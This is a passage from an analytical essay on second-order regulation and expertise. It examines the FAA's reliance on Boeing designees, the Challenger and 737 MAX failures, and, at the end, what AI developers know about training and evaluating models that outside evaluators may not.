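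According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, Collins and Evans barred mathematical questions from the test on the grounds that physicists do not use mathematics when they talk in meetings, referee papers or judge grant proposals. The reviewer put this to an experimenter in the field, who replied that mathematics was central to his work. The test therefore could not show whether Collins could tell if a calculation was right, which a regulator sometimes needs to know.

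This is also a problem for Premise 4, because seven of nine specialists could not tell a man who did the work from one who only talked about it. Collins understood the physics, so he was not an impostor, but a regulator who interviews designers to find the best ones may have the same difficulty.

In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins repeated the test with eight new questions and more people. Markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, so the highest possible total was 32. The average totals were as follows.

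| Who answered | Marked by four specialists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three other physicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

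With so few people, a difference of a point or two means little, but some of the gaps are large. When the specialists did the marking, the other physicists did hardly better than the social scientists, although one of those physicists had sat through seminars on the subject and read papers for review committees. General training in science did not help them much, so an agency cannot assume that any good engineer can follow specialists in a new field.

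Collins's own marks are the best evidence here for Premise 4. He could not do the physics, but he marked the specialists ten points above the other physicists, while the two social scientists who did not know his work could hardly tell anyone apart. Someone without contributory expertise can therefore recognise who knows a subject. An FAA official has a harder task, because almost everyone they meet is a specialist and they have to find out which specialists are careless or hiding something.

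Collins also misjudged the specialists' answer to a question about why physicists might build a detector underground. He believed that the main problem was moving air, whose changing density pulls on the mirrors, and that a shallow tunnel would be enough. But the specialists' understanding had changed since he learned the subject. By 2015 physicists were more worried about tiny ripples in the ground, which would require a much deeper tunnel. A regulator whose knowledge is ten years old may reject a correct answer just as confidently.

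He thought he could repair such gaps with a few emails or a short conversation, but losing track of the people was worse. When the first real signal arrived in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from the first two days, sent by 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of them, and reckoned he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He could not tell how seriously to take many of the messages without knowing the senders, and he thought it would take years to learn.

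This reverses the order of difficulty that Premise 4 suggests. Collins already had a good grasp of the physics, and he found it harder to keep up with the physicists than with the technical details. High staff turnover at the FAA would therefore have done damage in two ways, because new engineers needed time to learn whom to trust as well as how a flight control computer works. *Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014), which examines the evidence for gravitational waves, is even more pessimistic. It agrees that physicists assess one another partly through social encounters, but suggests that only other physicists are likely to have much success at it.

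Collins and Evans (2015) conjecture in *Expertise Revisited I* that a person with only interactional expertise could, in principle, match a practitioner in any test that involves language alone. This is their strongest claim, and they acknowledge that it may be wrong. They also warn against using the term to give someone a say in technical debates without first establishing that the person has the expertise. The warning applies to Downer, who attributes interactional expertise to the FAA's staff without reporting any test of it. The agency's engineers did not understand the 747-400's flight management system, and they seem to have lacked interactional expertise in it too.

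### Who decides who is an insider

Critics within STS attacked the idea of the core set. Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, objected to starting from core sets. Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, argued that policy disputes are usually about "what is going to count as relevant knowledge in the first place". If so, anyone who begins by identifying the experts has already taken a side in the dispute. She added that drawing the boundary of expertise can exclude important knowledge. Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, questioned treating expertise as fixed, since people confer the status of expert and may withhold it.

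Wynne's best-known research shows what can go wrong. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists advised the sheep farmers there. The scientists were reluctant to listen to the farmers, who knew how their sheep grazed and where rainwater ran on the hills, both of which affected the contamination.

Collins and Evans draw a lesson from this case that partly answers the critics. They say the farmers had contributory expertise, whatever their formal qualifications, and that the scientists should have learned from them. They would admit such people to technical decisions while keeping the general public, and scientists from unrelated fields, in a separate political role. They concede that core sets quarrel over their own boundaries. But governments usually have to act before the experts agree, so somebody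 has to decide whom to consult without waiting to see who turns out to be right. That is a fair description of a regulator's position, but it does not tell the regulator how to avoid the Cumbrian mistake, because those scientists also thought they had consulted the relevant experts.

Downer concedes that aviation has the same problem and gives the example of crash survivability. The FAA defines a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. Some campaigners reply that people could live through most crashes. Downer cites estimates that a human body could withstand the impact in about 80 percent of US airline accidents, and that fire, smoke or fumes caused about three quarters of the deaths in such accidents. The campaigners want smoke hoods, cabin sprinklers, child seats and rear-facing seats. Airlines have resisted because of the cost and because the equipment might put customers off. Downer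 argues that the FAA cannot push for these measures without contradicting its own definition of safety.

He exaggerates somewhat, since he also notes that the FAA requires escape chutes and less flammable upholstery. But the example shows how a core set of aircraft designers could leave out people with relevant knowledge, such as doctors who treat smoke inhalation and cabin crew who have led passengers out of burning aircraft. Engineers also have no special authority on whether a smoke hood is worth its price.

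Downer replies that judging people "merely replaces one set of issues with another, more tractable, set". This seems right when the question is whether a fan blade will hold. But when people disagree about what safety means, asking the most respected engineers does not make the disagreement easier to resolve, and may only hide it.

### What candour is worth

An invented example shows how much can depend on judging people well. Suppose that a regulator's staff would find half of the flaws in a design. An engineer inside the company would find 90 percent of them, but would report only a share *h* of those she found. If the regulator delegates the review to her, it learns of 0.9*h* of the flaws. Delegation is better when

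0.9*h* > 0.5, so *h* > 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56.

An insider who holds back two flaws in every five is thus still more useful than an honest official who understands less. The simplest argument for second-order regulation is that the regulator does not need to assess the design as long as it can tell whether *h* is above 0.56. Dishonesty is only one reason *h* might be low. An engineer may think a flaw is harmless, or her managers may press her to keep quiet, as some Boeing engineers complained during the years of the 737 MAX.

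Suppose the regulator oversees two companies whose designs have equally many flaws. At one company *h* is 0.9, and at the other it is 0.3. If the regulator delegates to the candid company and reviews the other's design itself, it finds about 66 percent of all the flaws. Delegating to both would find 54 percent, and reviewing both itself would find 50 percent. But if it mixes up the two companies, it finds only about 39 percent, which is less than if it had treated both the same way.

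The regulator can also review a design alongside the insider. If they find flaws independently of each other, together they find

1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.9*h*) = 0.5 + 0.45*h*.

The official's and the insider's findings may not be independent. In the worst case, the insider spots everything the official would spot, and as many as possible of the flaws she conceals are ones the official would miss. Together they then find only the larger of 0.5 and 0.9*h*.

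| Share the insider reports (*h*) | Regulator alone | Insider alone | Both, independently | Both, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 27% | 64% | 50% |
| 0.56 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 72% | 86% | 72% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 95% | 90% |

Even in the worst case, the regulator gets whichever of the two results is better without having to know *h*. If the reviews are independent, the regulator and the insiders would together find 77 percent of the flaws in both companies' designs, more than the regulator could find by delegating to the right company. Reviewing both designs would also take twice as much of the staff's time. An agency that keeps some technical ability therefore has less to lose from misjudging people, so the 1980 committee had good reason to want both designees and a more expert FAA.

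### The white box

If regulators do depend on judgements about people, they seldom say so publicly. Engineers call a device a black box when its users see only its inputs and outputs. Downer, borrowing a term from Wynne, says regulators "white box" a technology when they appear to open it to public view with published rules and measurements, while the judgements behind the measurements stay out of sight. The FAA chief who told senators that there was "no gray area" was presenting certification this way.

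Downer explains the habit partly by the authority of numbers, which the historian Theodore Porter had studied. Numbers and rules seem to leave officials no room for favouritism, so they reassure people who have no reason to trust those officials. Jasanoff thinks the preference is especially strong in the United States, which has a democratic suspicion of experts and many lawsuits. A regulator there who has to defend a decision in court would rather present a test result than say he has always found a certain engineer reliable.

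Downer says that the FAA's public literature rarely mentions designees. The agency's rules and guidance describe the designee system openly and at length, but ordinary passengers are unlikely to read them and may feel deceived when they learn who did the checking. Downer blames this reaction for the periodic outcries about the system and the investigations that follow.

He also considers white-boxing undemocratic. Few members of the public can assess a turbine blade, but anyone can have a sensible opinion on whether a manufacturer's interests match those of its passengers. People cannot debate that question if they think the tests settle everything. Wynne hoped that if experts admitted how much they relied on judgement, they and the public could discuss those judgements with more mutual respect.

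Yet Downer sees a case for the white box, which lets experts make unpleasant but necessary trade-offs without worrying about sensational news coverage. It also lets officials act on what they privately know about people without having to turn that knowledge into a procedure.

The first of these defences is weak, at least for aviation, because the FAA made the trade-offs in its bird-strike rule openly, and pilots and manufacturers argued with it in public comments. The second is better, because an official could hardly publish a list of engineers whom nobody respects. But secrecy also means that an engineer who loses the FAA's confidence because of gossip may never hear what people said and has no chance to answer it.

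### Audits and management plans

An agency could try to make these judgements more accountable by writing down what it looks for and checking every company against the list. The accounting scholar Michael Power explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why this may disappoint. Auditors who cannot examine all of an organisation's work examine its internal controls instead. The organisation learns to produce the records auditors want, and the audit can become a ritual that reassures everyone but reveals little about the work.

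The National Research Council advised examining design organisations and their processes. But a company asked for a manual on engineering integrity will produce one, and regulators may end up measuring how hard the makers tried by how much they wrote down. Such records still have some use, because an inspector can compare them with what engineers say in private to find out whether anyone follows them.

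In a 2003 article, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer described a similar practice, which they called management-based regulation, but their reasoning was more economic. A government can tell companies which equipment to use, or set a standard for the result and measure whether they meet it. Coglianese and Lazer argued that when companies differ too much for one method to suit them all, and results are hard to measure, the government may do better to require each company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. Under food safety rules of this kind, a meat processor identifies the stages at which contamination could occur, sets limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keeps records for inspectors.

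Coglianese and Lazer favoured relying on companies because companies already have the information or can get it more cheaply than the government can. This argument needs only the weak reading of Premise 3, since a regulator may sensibly leave much of the analysis to the manufacturer even if its own staff could learn to do it at great expense. The approach also does not depend on finding virtuous engineers, because inspectors can enforce the plan. But Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged that it is often unclear what counts as good management, so inspectors still need judgement. A food inspector who doubts a company's plan can also test the meat, but an aviation official has no similar test for a failure that should happen less than once in a billion hours.

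In *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, Mills and Reiss (2017) see trust between regulators and companies becoming more important as regulation moves from direct commands towards oversight of companies' processes. They studied the FAA's voluntary disclosure programmes, in which companies report their own violations and can usually avoid a penalty by fixing them. In the invented example, such a programme would raise *h* rather than just estimate it. The FAA has to be lenient enough for companies to keep reporting, but if it forgives everything, they have little reason to fix what they report.

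## Regulatory capture and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that relies on a company's engineers and forgives many of the company's mistakes can look to outsiders much like one the company controls. Critics have long said that the aviation industry controls the FAA, and they said so again after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The crashes are a good test of Downer's account because he wrote it nine years before the first one and could not have tailored it to fit them.

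### Capture and dependence

The best-known account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually want regulation and get it designed for their benefit, because a government can do things for companies that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled American air routes and had not let in any new major airline since 1938.

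When people say that an industry has captured a safety regulator, they usually mean that the regulator is too soft. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a more demanding test. Regulation must repeatedly serve the industry instead of the public, and the industry must have intended and caused this. In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak described a subtler process, cultural capture, in which officials side with an industry because they share its outlook or admire its people.

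Regulatory capture is different from dependence on an industry's knowledge, although Downer notes that writers on capture often list an information imbalance among its causes. A captured official may see a fault in a design and let it pass, while a dependent official would object to the fault but does not see it. If an agency's engineers object to a design and their managers overrule them to please the company, the agency's failure is not due to a lack of knowledge.

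The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff and published in September 2020, describes FAA managers who overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. One case concerned lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. Managers may have good reasons to overrule a specialist, but many of their staff doubted that they did. In a draft internal survey from early 2020, 43 percent of the FAA safety employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 34 percent said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report safety issues.

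Regulatory capture alone cannot explain the MAX crashes. The committee also blamed them on "regulatory capture", but most of its evidence about the software involved concerns things FAA engineers did not know.

### Whether manufacturers share the public's interest in safety

Defenders of the designee system answer the charge of capture by arguing that manufacturers also want their aircraft to be safe. The National Academies committee relied on this argument in 1980, as did GAO in 2004. Downer finds it credible. He quotes Charles Perrow's observation that the victims of air crashes are "neither hidden, random, nor delayed" and can include members of Congress. An engineer told Downer that everyone on a design team knows their families will fly on the aircraft.

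Downer's main evidence is the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, the public lost confidence in it, although he doubts that the statistics justified this. TWA took out full-page advertisements saying that it owned none, and American Airlines advertised that it flew certain routes only with Boeings. Airlines cancelled their options to buy the DC-10, few bought its successor, and McDonnell Douglas eventually had to merge with Boeing.

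The DC-10's history is also evidence against the argument. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the pilots landed safely. Two weeks later Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor that built the fuselage, warned his managers in a memo that the doors would come open again and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. His managers did not pass the warning on, partly because they feared they would have to pay for the changes. The head of the FAA had dropped a planned order to fix the doors after the manufacturer promised to do it voluntarily. In March 1974 a door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

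McDonnell Douglas had strong reasons to prevent that crash, but the engineer who understood the danger did not control the money, and the market punished the company only afterwards. Downer himself raises similar doubts. He points out that manufacturers stake their survival on new designs, that an engineer who helped build a system is not its most impartial judge, and that certification would be unnecessary if self-interest were enough.

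Boeing's losses on the MAX were even larger. By January 2020 the company expected the crisis to cost it more than $18 billion, far more than making the software safer beforehand could plausibly have cost. If its managers had understood the risk, they would have fixed the software out of self-interest. They also had more immediate incentives to finish on time. The House committee found that senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to mark milestones such as the first flight. After that flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to schedule.

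The shared-interest argument therefore assumes that the company recognises its own risks. The *Challenger* disaster shows how a group of competent engineers can gradually stop recognising a risk.

### How engineers came to accept the risk to Challenger

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because its rubber O-rings did not seal properly in the cold. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the view, held by many people, that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to their schedule. She had begun with a similar suspicion but changed her mind after years in the archives.

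Engineers first found gas damage on a seal after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design was supposed to prevent any. They investigated, calculated that the seal could survive much worse, noted that there was a second seal behind it, and classed the risk as acceptable. More damage appeared on later flights, all of which returned safely. The engineers came to expect some damage, and they compared each new case with the previous ones instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. At each step the engineers followed NASA's rules and reported what they had found.

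On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, because the coldest previous launch, at that temperature, had leaked gas seriously. NASA officials pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. By the engineers' own usual standards, the evidence about cold was weak. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

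That remark suggests that pressure mattered more than Vaughan's explanation implies. Not everybody had come to accept the damage, either. Six months earlier, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in a memo that the seals could cost lives. But if Vaughan is even partly right, a regulator who judged these engineers by their honesty and diligence would have approved of nearly all of them, because people cannot disclose a danger they no longer recognize. To discover the danger, the regulator would have had to find Boisjoly or examine the seals.

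### What MCAS did

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus, the A320neo. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, and in some manoeuvres they made the nose rise too readily. Boeing countered this with flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

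Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. In March 2016 the heads of the MAX programme approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds, because the aircraft did not otherwise meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall. Air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the maximum movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and that the new version could act without a second signal indicating high g-forces. According to the House committee, Boeing did not analyse what would happen if the redesigned system failed.

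After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and its own staff to review how it had certified the flight controls. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team's chairman described how MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He suggested that poor communication might partly explain why nobody dealt with the consequences.

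On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS shortly after take-off from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The same fault had occurred on that aircraft the day before. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, had realised that the crew could cut the power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019 MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off.

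FAA officials understood far more about MCAS by the second crash than at the first. According to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020), the agency's certification engineers first reviewed the system in detail after the Lion Air accident. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a software change, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had reminded pilots how to switch off the stabiliser's motor, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. It misjudged how much time there was and how well pilots would cope, and closer knowledge of the design would not necessarily have prevented that mistake.

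### What the FAA knew before the crashes

The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing. Its staff had chosen to concentrate on features they considered riskier, such as the larger engines and changed landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

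Boeing had encouraged that view of MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, its employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system, because calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing designee agreed to the plan, and the House committee found no evidence that the designee told the FAA about it. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing the later changes to MCAS, including its greater power to lower the nose.

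In March 2016, within hours of approving the redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. It obtained a January 2017 email in which a Boeing pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to delete MCAS from a draft training document as well. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022, but Boeing had admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

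However, AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, while key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. Boeing withheld information, but the FAA also failed to pass on what its flight-test staff knew.

Knowledge of MCAS was also incomplete within Boeing. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told House staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the engineers under him, although none of them formally reported to him. He also did not know that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots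 respond within four seconds. Teal was therefore able to run the MAX programme without the closeness to the technology that Downer attributes to manufacturers.

Downer later argued that airliners are safe because new models closely resemble old ones, but the MAX also exposes a weakness in this explanation. The MAX was the thirteenth model of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the agency's Changed Product Rule, the maker of a derivative model must reassess only the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA had followed the rule, but that the process did not adequately account for how the changes combined. A company also has a reason to describe its changes as small, because it saves money if the regulator agrees.

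### Who chose and managed the designees

Downer's June 2009 account describes designees whom the FAA appointed individually. That year, Boeing moved to an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a type of company-run unit that the FAA's 2005 rule allowed. Boeing now selected and managed the engineers who acted for the FAA. The FAA supervised the unit as an organisation and approved its procedures.

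This took away much of what Downer thought made regulation by trust possible, because FAA staff now dealt less directly with individual engineers and more with the company's managers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended examining whether the ODA process had become so bureaucratic that it stifled necessary communication. Its members also wanted designees to be able to talk to FAA engineers "without fear of punitive action or process violation", which suggests that some designees thought talking to them directly might break the rules.

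The 2019 Joint Authorities Technical Review did not oppose letting Boeing employees do certification work on the FAA's behalf. According to the review, the extent of this delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays involved. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience of key technical aspects of the MAX.

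Several surveys asked Boeing's designees about pressure from the company.

| Survey | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2016 | Designees who responded | 39 percent perceived undue pressure; 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it |
| Boeing, 2019 | About 60 percent of the designees it asked | 44 percent reported undue pressure; 37 percent were concerned about retaliation |
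| FAA, 2021 | 32 Boeing staff | 35 percent raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence |
| Boeing, 2022 | Designees who responded | 49 percent said that interference had eased, 45 percent saw no change and 6 percent said it was worse |

The House committee obtained the 2016 survey results from a whistleblower. The Spokesman-Review reported the 2019 and 2022 results, and Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* gives the 2019 response rate, which was 60 percent. Of those who responded that year, 44 percent had felt pressure. If none of the nonrespondents had felt pressure, the share among everyone asked would have been about 26 percent. If all of them had, it would have been about 66 percent. Even the lower figure would be worrying in a group whose purpose is to judge independently.

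The FAA's result, reported in Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, is less precise. Stars and Stripes (2021) noted that the agency had interviewed only 32 people and planned to survey all 1,400 in the unit. In a random sample of 32, a result of 35 percent is compatible with a true figure of about 20 to 50 percent. The individual answers are more informative. MarketBeat quotes a designee who had to sit down with a manager and explain "why I can't approve something". The designee indicated that the company then looked for someone else to approve it. This designee resisted the pressure, but that does not protect passengers if a colleague signs instead.

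None of these surveys shows that pressure affected MCAS, and the official investigations differ on how much it affected the MAX. The foreign and American specialists heard of undue pressure on designees working on the aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general found evidence of pressure at Boeing during the same years but, according to Insurance Journal, none directly related to the MAX.

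### Tacit, withheld or pressured

A lack of tacit knowledge explains only some of these failures. The table sorts the main ones by whether the missing knowledge was tacit, someone withheld information, or someone pressured the people making the judgments.

| Failure | Kind | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test pilot's slow response | Withheld | A duty to disclose such results |
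| Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system | Withheld | The same duty, and an official who asked what had changed |
| Certification documents did not reflect the 2016 redesign | Withheld or overlooked | A rule that changes trigger a new safety assessment |
| Designees' concerns about MCAS did not reach the FAA | Pressured, or dismissed in good faith | Direct contact between designees and FAA engineers |
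| FAA managers overruled specialists on other Boeing designs | Pressured | Protection for specialists who object |
| Nobody foresaw how pilots would react to many alarms at once | Partly tacit | Specialists in human behaviour, and tests with ordinary airline pilots |
| Nobody assessed how MCAS affected the aircraft as a whole | Partly tacit | Experienced engineers who reviewed the whole system |

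Most of the decisive facts about MCAS could be stated plainly and were not tacit knowledge. The software relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, and could now move the tail much further than before, and a test pilot had taken over ten seconds to respond. An FAA engineer who learned all four facts would have had good reason to worry, even without having worked on the design.

The concerns that designees raised inside Boeing are harder to classify. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, another raised the possibility of faulty sensor readings, but Boeing's test pilots discounted it. When a different engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot could end up with the tail badly out of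 position. The House committee does not claim that managers silenced these people. As with the shuttle's seals, experienced colleagues saw a warning sign and judged it acceptable.

Tacit knowledge helps explain why the FAA did not ask better questions. Someone has to understand flight controls to suspect that a small addition to the trim system might be dangerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's documents were so extensive and fragmented that it was difficult to assess whether the system fully complied with the rules. The team also reported that the FAA had very few experts on how people interact with machines. In Collins's terms, much of the missing knowledge was relational, so better questions could have brought it out.

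The same review counts against the strong reading of Premise 3. Its members, who had not taken part in certifying the MAX, met for four weeks in total, spent two of them going through documents held by Boeing, and identified many specific weaknesses. This shows that outsiders could understand the design once they had access and a reason to look. It does not show that they would have found the problem in 2016, because they knew which system to examine only after it had caused two crashes. They said they could not reach a conclusion on aircraft maintenance, in which none of them was an expert.

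### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. In the meantime, FAA engineers examined the redesigned MCAS themselves. A separate board, which the FAA (2022) described as an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing, also evaluated it. Even this more direct review depended on Boeing to some extent. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee accused the company of inappropriately influencing FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

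The committee's senior Republicans, quoted in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that some of its assumptions needed another look. The Democratic staff replied, in effect, that a process that approves such an aircraft must be flawed. Both parties still supported the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020.

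The Act addressed several of the failures in the table. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how those systems can fail. The FAA must approve each designee a company selects and assign its own staff to advise them. Companies that interfere with designees face fines. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it can delegate findings about critical design features. This last rule required the agency to understand more of the machine, so Congress evidently did not consider that impossible.

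In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the structure of Boeing's unit still did not ensure that designees were independent enough. The office made 14 recommendations and still lists two as open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair nearby rivets, and Boeing had no record of the removal. An inspector needs no tacit knowledge of aircraft design to notice a missing bolt, but has to look before the cabin wall covers it. DOT OIG (2024) found that the FAA did not use data to decide which parts of Boeing's production to audit. This was the ordinary kind of regulatory failure that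 Downer illustrates with restaurant inspections.

The following month, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported to the FAA. According to The Air Current, the panel thought that Boeing's reorganisation of the designee unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* adds that Boeing was losing engineers with enough experience to assess safety requirements, and was not hiring enough to replace them. If that continues, a regulator that delegates to the manufacturer for its close knowledge of the aircraft will get less of that knowledge.

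The FAA took back some work it had long delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so issuing them requires less judgement than approving the design. After the door-plug accident the agency also limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

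In 2025 the FAA began to restore some of this trust. It renewed Boeing's designee authority for three years from June. In late September it let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, with company and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. In October it raised the 737 MAX production limit to 42 a month. Alternating is a sensible test of that trust, because the agency can compare the faults Boeing's staff find with those its own inspectors find on similar aircraft.

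Two weeks before it announced the return of the certificates, however, the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. In one case, an employee outside the designee unit had pressed a designee to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the designee had found that it did not meet the standards. Congress had outlawed such interference three years earlier. The FAA did learn of the interference, which is some sign of improvement.

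### Whether trust failed or the FAA assessed it badly

The MAX case can be read as refuting regulation by trust. Downer expected engineers' serious doubts about a design to reach the FAA. Designees at Boeing had asked about the single sensor and repeated activation, and four of them knew about the test pilot's slow response. The House committee found no evidence that any of those four told the agency about it. The FAA had appointed insiders to keep it informed, but it learned nothing from them on the most important question. Better judgement of character would not have solved this, because many of the people involved seem to have believed that the system was safe.

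The other reading is that the FAA assessed Boeing badly. In 2009 it gave up much of its say in choosing the designees and much of its direct contact with them, so it was no longer practicing the second-order regulation Downer described. It also had reason to be wary of Boeing. In December 2015, while the FAA was certifying the MAX, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases and promised to improve its compliance. An agency that took second-order regulation seriously would have treated this as a reason to keep more of the certification work, but the FAA handed Boeing the final approval of MCAS.

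The second reading explains more of the evidence. Boeing's own 2016 survey showed that many designees felt pressure, and the FAA could have asked them the same questions cheaply and anonymously. But assessing people better would probably not have been enough, because someone at the agency also had to know enough about flight controls to see why the answers mattered, as the FAA's specialist on cracks had with the 777.

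The 737 MAX case counts most strongly against Downer's claim that regulators assess people *in lieu of* aircraft because they have no choice. The FAA had reserved the review of MCAS for itself and then chose to give it up. Its engineers reviewed the system in detail after the Lion Air crash, when they were no closer to the design than before but had a stronger reason to look. The designee who asked about the single sensor in 2015 could have given them that reason three years earlier.

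## What AI developers know that outside evaluators do not

Someone at Boeing could have told the FAA most of what it needed to know about MCAS in a few sentences. Whether outsiders could judge an advanced AI model as easily, given enough disclosure, depends on what its developers know and in what form they know it. The most advanced models today are large language models, which companies such as OpenAI train on enormous amounts of text and then train further for tasks such as writing software. Outside groups test the same models, and in 2026 several prominent results depended heavily on how the tests were run or scored.

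### The know-how a laboratory could hold

Training a large model is slow and expensive, so a company can make few full-size attempts. Its staff have to choose the data, decide how to mix it and notice early when a run is going wrong. People who have watched many runs probably recognise trouble sooner than people who have only read about them. A company also has little reason to publish its failed runs.

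Developers also practise elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. A score depends on how testers word the task, how long they let the model work and what harness they use. A harness is the software that feeds the model information, carries out the actions it chooses and determines how much of its earlier work it can see. Developers build harnesses for their own products, so they learn which ones suit their models.

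When a strong model fails an easy question, the fault may lie in the model, the test harness or the question, and people get better at telling which with practice. Staff who use a new model for their own work may also notice a behavior that appears once in ten thousand tasks, which an outsider with two weeks of access would probably miss.

These claims are inferred from what the work involves, and for the craft of training they rest on little more than an analogy with lasers and aircraft. Published documents are a poor source of evidence about knowledge that nobody writes down. Collins found such knowledge among laser builders by asking whether anyone had succeeded from written sources alone, and a sociologist could ask AI teams the same question. Without evidence of that kind, the claim that training craft is largely tacit is only a reasonable guess.

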